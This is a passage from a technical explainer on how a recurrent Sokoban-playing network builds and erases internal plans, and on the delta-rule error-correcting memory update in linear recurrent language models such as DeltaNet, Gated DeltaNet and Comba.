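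In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, individual channels already contain the plan, so no probe is necessary. Strong activation at a square in a "box-right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. (Some channels use negative values for this, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board.) The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand:

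| What the channel marks | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some of these cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. Having both lets a plan use the same square twice. Suppose the agent must push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The short-term right channel is active at that square and keeps the input gate of a short-term down channel closed, while a long-term down channel stores the later push. After the first push, the inhibition ends, the input gate opens, and the stored push enters the short-term down channel. The number units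 in Lakretz and colleagues' language model also used closed input gates, but to protect a stored value.

To turn the plan into an action, the agent channels copy the box pushes, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. They also add the agent's path to the box. Four of the next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the other four spread it over the whole board, where the final part of the network uses it.

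### How a path grows and how a wall erases it

A convolution applies a small grid of weights, called a kernel, around every square. The first kernels respond to the picture of the board by activating path channels next to boxes and targets. Extension kernels then copy each activation to the next square. Some extend paths forward from boxes while others extend them backward from targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

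Walls and targets add negative values to the path channels, which stop a path from extending further. The extension kernels copy negative values just as they copy positive ones, so a negative value at a wall spreads back along the path that led there. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions also inhibit one another, and usually only the strongest stays active.

The kernels for extension and competition feed all four parts of the cell. These parts stood out in the cases the researchers traced:

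| Step | Part of the cell |
|---|---|
| Starting a path from the picture | Output gate |
| Extending the path | Candidate and output gate |
| Stopping and erasing it | Output gate, with a negative value |
| Holding back a rival direction | Input gate |
| Releasing a push stored for later | Input gate and output gate |
| Collecting the next action | Forget gate |

A small invented level shows how the erasing works. The floor is open to the left of this grid and above it, so the agent can get behind the box.

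| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | box | floor | floor | wall |
| **b** | floor | wall | wall | wall |
| **c** | floor | floor | target | wall |

Pushing the box right along row a leads to a dead end. The agent has to push it down twice and then right twice. Suppose that in the box-right channel, each square's new value is 0.4 times its old value plus 0.3 times the value of each neighbor in the row, and the sight of the box adds 0.3 at a1. If the wall had no effect, the values would settle at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Now let the wall square take the value −1:

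| Ticks after the wall takes effect | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.34 | −0.25 |
| Many | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The negative signal moves back one square per tick and reaches the box on the third tick. If the box-down channel has a value of 0.7 at a1, "right" starts with a higher value than "down" but falls to 0.69 after the fourth tick, leaving "down" higher. Competition between the two would then widen the gap. The real network has nonlinear cells and three layers per tick, so a path can grow by several squares per move.

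Taufeeque and colleagues observed the same process in a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned, and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back and weakened the first choice at the junction. The path that grew in the other direction met the one coming from the box.

When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is expected because short-term channels also weaken when a rival direction wins. Together with the single-level test, this is good causal evidence that negative values erase failed paths.

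### Does the agent follow the plan?

The researchers also set the stored values of whole groups of channels to zero at every move and let the network recompute those values from the current picture and the other channels. The cleared channels could still take part in the calculation, but they couldn't carry anything over from earlier moves.

| Channels cleared | Drop in solve rate on medium-difficulty levels |
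|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The last two rows compare equal numbers of channels, so the path channels carry much more of the memory the network needs. This test doesn't show that their content works as a plan. To test that, the researchers altered the channels in 10,000 situations to try to change the agent's next action. They compared the results with those of probes from an earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024).

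| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement only | 86.3% |
| Agent movement only | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels sit just before the output, so their near-perfect scores confirm that they are labeled correctly but are little evidence about planning. The box-movement score is more informative. Agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the researchers also included moves that push one, which lowered the agent-movement score. They counted an intervention as a success if any alternative direction worked. The 2024 study instead averaged over all directions, and the box probe scored 49.3%.

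Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's whole route by altering the network's state. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by either kind of route. Their changes suppressed the short route and suggested the first step of the long one. When they altered the top layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of the first set and pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of the second. With random changes of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

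Bush and colleagues repeated the suppression at every move, which may have been necessary. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a roundabout route for four moves in a nearly empty level, then stopped intervening. The network dropped that route and followed a shorter one. The network receives the board as input at every tick and can build a new plan from it, so this apparent recovery from a disturbance doesn't require comparing the imposed route with anything.

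### Stretching the plan to larger boards

If extension kernels build the plan, strengthening them should help the network plan longer routes. The original network solved a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares. It solved the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. Its path activations faded after 10 to 15 squares, much as the values in the small example shrink with distance from the box.

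Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the state by a constant. The final part of the network fits only 10-by-10 boards, so they replaced it with a simpler readout. The altered network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level at 40 by 40. The main text gives the constant for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2. The appendix also shows that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere became chaotic. The random gated networks discussed earlier also became chaotic when their recurrent weights were too strong.

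The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. The researchers trained four more networks of the same design and labeled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear inhibition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones on the original network, so the channel counts are rough. Networks of other designs may learn a different method.

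### Why extra thinking time helps

Before anyone had looked inside these networks, Guez and colleagues found a sign of planning in their behavior. When they made trained networks wait up to 10 steps at the start of a level, while the board stayed the same, the networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A plain LSTM without the map-like state didn't improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues reproduced this in 2024. Six waiting steps raised the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium-difficulty levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. In levels that the network solved only after waiting, acting immediately led it to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

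The plan improves during the wait. When Bush and colleagues gave their network five waiting steps, or 15 extra ticks, their probes' readings matched the agent's later moves more and more closely. In the 2024 study, a network without recurrence also contained a readable plan, but it had to rebuild the plan at every move, so it couldn't improve the plan by waiting.

The network also learned to take extra steps to plan. At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Plans were worse than usual at the start of these cycles and improved faster than usual during them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced cycles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent still followed the same route for at least the next 30 steps in at least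 60% of levels.

A controller that delayed its action whenever it detected a large error would behave similarly. But a probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, and nobody has found a signal for "plan not ready." The agent might circle only because no path is strong enough yet to determine its next move.

### Search or error correction?

The negative value at a wall marks one push as impossible. Unlike a controller's error signal, it doesn't measure how far the plan is from working. The network also corrects the plan before the agent acts on it, while the board is unchanged.

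The network checks the plan against a partial, learned model of the game. Its extension kernels encode where a box will be after each push, and its responses to walls rule out impossible pushes. It builds several possible paths, drops the ones that fail and keeps a strong one. This is closer to search than to reducing a measured error.

This is a limited kind of search, though. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense, because they couldn't find a separate value for each plan. The path channels found later do contain competing paths, and their activations act somewhat like values, since the path with the strongest activation wins.

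The network usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, without comparing their lengths. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer path because its activation arrived more strongly, even though training penalizes every step. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

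The 2025 paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The evidence suggests that the network plans internally by connecting boxes to targets. This planning counts as optimization only if the term covers a rule that favors the first strong connection.

The network uses feedback from the board while it carries out its plan. When the agent or a box moves, the new picture erases the completed step from the path channels. Bush and colleagues added a wall in the middle of some levels, across an obvious route, and their network dropped that route and planned another, whereas a memorized sequence of moves would have run into the wall.

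This still doesn't require the network to compare the expected board with the observed one, because a new wall could act on the path channels just as an old one does. Researchers could test this by showing the network the same position twice, once with a wall that has just appeared and once with a wall that was there from the start. A network that detects the mismatch should respond differently to the new wall, beyond any difference caused by the old plan still in its memory.

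### What remains unexplained

The most obvious gap is the 21 unlabeled channels. They belong to the group of 37 whose memory matters less, but clearing that group's memory still lowered the solve rate by 10.5%, and no one has measured how much of the drop came from the unlabeled channels. The labels of the other channels are approximate. For the box-movement channels, predictions based on the board and the agent's future moves had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations. Many individual extension kernels also don't match the simple pattern in their average.

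Some behavior is still unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan the network settles on, for no apparent reason. Bush and colleagues saw their network plan to push two boxes to the same target and then reassign one of them, but in one level from the 2024 study the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target indefinitely.

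## What changes when error correction is written into the update rule?

The Sokoban network drops a failed path without comparing it with a target. Some newer recurrent models do make a comparison at every step, because their designers wrote a subtraction into the update rule. These are linear recurrent models, not LSTMs or GRUs. *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 among the large language models that use layers of this general type.

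### A memory made of pairs

The state of these models is a matrix $S$ instead of a vector. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The key works as an address, and the value is the content to store there. The simplest version, linear attention, only ever adds:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

where $o_t$ is the output. If a key has length 1, multiplying $v k^\top$ by $k$ gives back $v$, so a query equal to the key retrieves the value. The other stored pairs interfere, though. Reading the memory at an earlier key $k_j$ gives

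$$S_t k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i^\top k_j)\, v_i$$

The sum is zero if the other keys are all perpendicular to $k_j$, but keys with 64 entries allow only 64 mutually perpendicular directions. Nearly perpendicular keys can be good enough. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a circuit that stores pairs by addition and retrieves them this way. The worst case is a key that occurs twice, because the memory then returns the sum of the old and new values.

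### The delta rule as one gradient step

Suppose we want the memory to return $v_t$ when it is read at $k_t$. We can measure how far off it is with a squared recall error, whose gradient with respect to $S$ is simple:

$$\ell(S) = \tfrac12\,\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_S\,\ell = (S k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

One step of gradient descent from $S_{t-1}$, with step size $b_t$, gives the delta rule:

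$$S_t = S_{t-1} + b_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

*OSDN* (2026) derives the update of DeltaNet, the basic model of this family, in the same way. The network computes $b_t$, which normally lies between 0 and 1, from the current token.

Additive writing is a gradient step too, but on a different objective, $-v_t^\top S k_t$, which rewards any overlap between the recalled value and the new one. Yuhe Hu (2026) points out in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* that the gradient of this objective doesn't contain $S$. The network therefore writes the same thing whatever the memory already holds.

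Take one key of length 1 that holds the value 1, and write the value 3 to it several times:

| Writes | Additive | Delta rule, $b = 1$ | Delta rule, $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 2.75 |

With the delta rule, each write removes a fraction $b$ of the remaining error, which is the difference between the value stored for a key and the new value for that key. A GRU unit approaches its candidate by the same formula, but the candidate may be unrelated to the old state, so the difference between them may not be an error.

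The correction reduces interference between keys but does not eliminate it. Suppose the key (1, 0) holds 1, and we write 3 to the key (0.6, 0.8) with $b = 1$. The second key already recalls 0.6 because the two keys overlap, so the delta rule adds only the missing 2.4. The second key then recalls 3, but the first now recalls 2.44 instead of 1. With additive writing, the second key would recall 3.6 and the first 2.8.

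The memory's stability depends on direction. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives the eigenvalues of the update as $1 - b$ along the key and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. A disturbance along the current key shrinks, while one perpendicular to it persists without growing. A line attractor also combines stability in some directions with lasting storage in others, but here each token sets a new direction to stabilize.

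The same formula can also act as a switch instead of correcting errors. *DeltaProduct* (2025) explains that allowing $b$ to reach 2 lets a single layer track whether a count is odd or even, as van Rossem and Saxe's ungated network did. With $b = 2$ and a supplied value of 0, a stored 1 becomes −1, and the next such write turns it back into 1. These writes don't reduce the error, because each one overshoots the supplied value by as much as the memory was off before, but the alternating sign records whether the number of writes is odd or even.

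### Adding a forget gate

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. The memory decays first, and the correction then uses what is left:

$$\bar S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \bar S_t + b_t\,(v_t - \bar S_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The gate affects everything in the memory, while the correction affects only what the current key addresses. Suppose one key holds 1 and a perpendicular key holds 2. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the gate reduces these values to 0.9 and 1.8. Writing 3 to the first key with $b = 0.5$ then changes its value to 1.95 and leaves the second at 1.8.

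Repeating that write brings the value for the first key to 2.73 instead of 3, because the decay undoes part of each correction. Similarly, a room that loses heat settles below its reference temperature under proportional control.

The correction can't remove outdated information if its replacement is written to a different address. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) identifies this limitation in the whole family of models. The forget gate can remove the old information, but only by fading other content too.

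Unlike the gain in a Kalman filter, the gain $b_t$ in Gated DeltaNet does not automatically fall as evidence accumulates, because it depends on the layer's current input and not on its memory. A layer can lower $b_t$ after many readings only if a lower layer passes it information about those readings.

### Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 by the same formula

Without the correction, Gated DeltaNet's update is the same as Mamba-2's. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) also describes models of the Mamba family as adding their input directly, without subtracting what the memory holds for that key. The last column shows where the value stored for a key settles after repeated writes of 3, with $b = 0.5$ and, where there is a forget gate, $\alpha = 0.9$.

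| Model | New memory $S_t$ | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_{t-1} + v k^\top$ | never settles |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha S_{t-1} + b\,v k^\top$ | 15 |
| DeltaNet | $S_{t-1}(I - b\,kk^\top) + b\,v k^\top$ | 3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha S_{t-1}(I - b\,kk^\top) + b\,v k^\top$ | 2.73 |
| RWKV-7 | $S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w) - \kappa\,(a \odot \kappa)^\top\big) + v k^\top$ | depends on $\kappa$ and $k$ |

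Mamba-2's forget gate keeps the stored value from growing forever, but the level it reaches has little to do with the value supplied.

RWKV-7 (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*) is the most flexible of the five. In its update, which *SANE* (2026) writes out, every channel has its own decay rate $w$ and learning rate $a$, and the removal key $\kappa$ can differ from the write key $k$. RWKV-7 can behave like the delta rule when the two keys match. When they differ, it removes content at one key and writes at another, so no single error describes the step.

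### Comba, a model designed as closed-loop control

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Bilinear RNNs with Closed-loop Control*, describe these designs in the language of control engineering. They call Mamba-2 open-loop because nothing read from its memory affects what it writes. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 do have such feedback, but in their view a strictly closed-loop model must also correct its output. Their model, Comba, does both:

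$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t - \rho\, b_t\, k_t k_t^\top\big) + b_t\, v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\,(q_t - d\,k_t)$$

$\rho$ is a learned factor between 0 and 1 (the paper uses a different symbol), so the model subtracts less than the delta rule would. The learned number $d$ sets the strength of the output correction.

Although the model is named after closed-loop control, its weaker subtraction means that the update no longer drives the recall error to zero. With $\alpha = 1$ and $b = \rho = 0.5$, for example, repeatedly writing 3 to a key makes the stored value settle at 6. This needn't hurt performance, because later layers can rescale the output. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) loosens the subtraction in another way, with separate gates for erasing and writing. Both designs suggest that exact error correction isn't the designers' goal. Gated DeltaNet-2 had the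 best overall results among the recurrent models compared in the paper, and its clearest advantage was in retrieving facts from long texts.

Comba's output correction subtracts $d$ times whatever the memory holds for the current key, which is equivalent to changing the query from $q$ to $q - dk$. This isn't feedback in the usual sense either, because the update doesn't compare the output with a desired output, and the corrected output doesn't enter the next memory update. The feedback in Comba is the subtraction in the memory update, which DeltaNet already had.

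Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a Comba model with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and another with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The other two columns show average scores on six commonsense tests and on six tests of recalling information from a text.

| Model | Perplexity (Wikitext) | Commonsense | Recall |
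|---|---|---|---|
| **340M parameters** | | | |
| Transformer | 28.39 | 41.35% | 31.68% |
| RWKV-7 | 25.74 | 42.79% | 29.71% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 26.47 | 42.21% | 24.80% |
| Comba | 24.15 | 43.36% | 30.40% |
| Comba, no output correction | 25.49 | 42.45% | 28.21% |
| Comba, full-strength subtraction ($\rho = 1$) | 24.56 | 43.13% | 29.72% |
| **1.3B parameters** | | | |
| Transformer | 17.61 | 49.93% | 37.31% |
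| Gated DeltaNet | 17.14 | 49.58% | 32.29% |
| Comba ($d$ starts at 1) | 16.01 | 51.91% | 36.96% |
| Comba, no output correction | 16.94 | 49.72% | 34.49% |

Comba beat Gated DeltaNet on all three measures at both sizes and came close to the transformer on recall. Its forward pass was also about 40% faster than Gated DeltaNet's. On LongBench, a set of long-input tasks, it averaged 19.16 against Gated DeltaNet's 18.61, though it did worse on summarization and code. A small version for images classified 76.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, 4.1 points more than a transformer of similar size.

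The output correction accounts for much of the improvement. Weakening the subtraction made only a small difference, which could be chance because Hu, Pan and colleagues report a single random seed. More importantly, none of their ablations removes the subtraction from the memory update. The comparison with Mamba doesn't isolate the subtraction's effect either, because the two models differ in many other ways. The results show that Comba is a good design, but they don't measure how much of its performance comes from feedback.

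### The loop is inside the memory

The delta rule does well on the first three of the four tests for feedback control. It computes an error, $v - Sk$, and reduces that error when $b$ is between 0 and 1. Raising the supplied value by 0.1 raises the recalled value by $0.1b$, as it should for a controller with gain $b$. These properties follow from the equation, so no experiment is needed to show them.

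The fourth test is whether performance depends on a closed loop. In a delta-rule layer, the only loop runs from the memory back to itself, and there is no plant, just as there was none for the sentiment networks. The reference is also odd, because the layer computes its own from each token, and the key and value usually change with the next token.

The delta rule therefore belongs with KalmanNet among the networks that correct an estimate, and in both, a designer built the error into the update. The recall error is a third kind of error, a loss whose gradient step happens while the network runs and changes only $S$. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes this as a slow network, with fixed weights, that trains a fast one.

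Integral DeltaNet needs a similar check, since its name suggests integral action. Oh and colleagues begin with a case that a single memory can't handle. Three keys satisfy $k_1 = k_2 + k_3$, and the correct answers are "no" for the first and "yes" for the other two. Linear attention gets two answers wrong. With the best possible gates, Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet each still get one wrong, because the value recalled at $k_1$ is always the sum of the other two. Oh and colleagues add a second memory, which in its simplest form is

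$$X_t = \lambda_t S_t + (1 - \lambda_t)X_{t-1}$$

The model reads from both, and in this example it can get all three answers right. But $X$ is a running average of past memories. It doesn't accumulate errors, so it plays no part in removing a lasting offset.

### What trained models do with the correction

The strongest evidence on whether trained models need the subtraction comes from Yuhe Hu's experiments on TTT (test-time training) layers. The memory in a TTT layer is a small model that takes gradient steps as the layer processes its input. TTT-Linear uses a squared recall error, as the delta rule does, but normalizes the recalled value first.

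At the start of training, that normalization almost exactly cancels the part of the update that comes from the recalled value. It no longer did so in three released models after training, where the gradient from this part averaged 25% to 32% of the size of the whole gradient. Training had therefore created some dependence on the recalled value, though this measurement can't show that the models benefited from it.

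To find out, Hu removed that part from two trained models while they read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Change to the running model | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Recalled value removed from the error | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Same, with the size of each write restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No memory updates at all | 54.18 | 50.56 |

The models depended heavily on writing to memory and only slightly on the subtraction. This result could understate the subtraction's importance, because the remaining update still depends on the memory through the normalization, and a novel may seldom require the model to replace one stored value with another. A better test would use texts in which a fact changes, such as a meeting that moves from Tuesday to Friday. If the subtraction helps the model replace old values, removing it should make the model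 answer "Tuesday" more often.

A network can even learn to work with an update that makes the recall error worse. Hu trained a small classifier with a plain squared error and reversed the sign of its memory updates throughout training. It still reached 70.4% accuracy on eight classes, compared with 79.5% for the normal version. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained a larger model on language with reversed updates and found no loss in performance, with a perplexity of 16.19 compared with 16.43 before. But that model used the additive objective, so it had no error to correct, and the trained weights could compensate for the change of sign. Reversing the sign in Hu's language models after training, by contrast, raised their perplexity above 1,500.

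In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) added small patterns to the memory of a Gated DeltaNet layer in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3.5, then measured how the scores of possible next tokens changed later. For the eight patterns tested, a formula that used only the forget gates, the query and the output weights, with no correction term, predicted the changes with a median R² of 0.98. The correction has almost no effect when later keys are nearly perpendicular to the added pattern. These patterns faded with the rest of the memory and were not corrected.

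Simple recall doesn't seem to require the correction either. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models to read 32 pairs of symbols and return the partner of one of them. The largest DeltaNet gave the right answer an average probability of 84.8%, compared with 90.3% for Mamba, which has no correction. The researchers also corrupted the relevant key and then restored the original activations entering the second layer. DeltaNet recovered only when they restored the activations at the final query, so its first layer had done the recall by itself. However, this intervention can't separate the effect of writing from that of subtracting.

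The correction strength $b$ may depend more on which information is relevant to the task than on how wrong the model's memory is. Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal (2026), in *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, trained a Gated DeltaNet to store three mathematical functions, then apply one of them to a new input after seeing a few examples of that function. When the model reread the definitions after the examples, the pattern of $b$ in its last layer varied with the function the task required. The researchers used these patterns to train another model to choose which parts to reread. Its average squared error was 0.005, compared with a median of 0.017 for models that read everything once. In this task, $b$ works partly as a signal of relevance. Testing whether it also responds to recall error would require varying that error separately.
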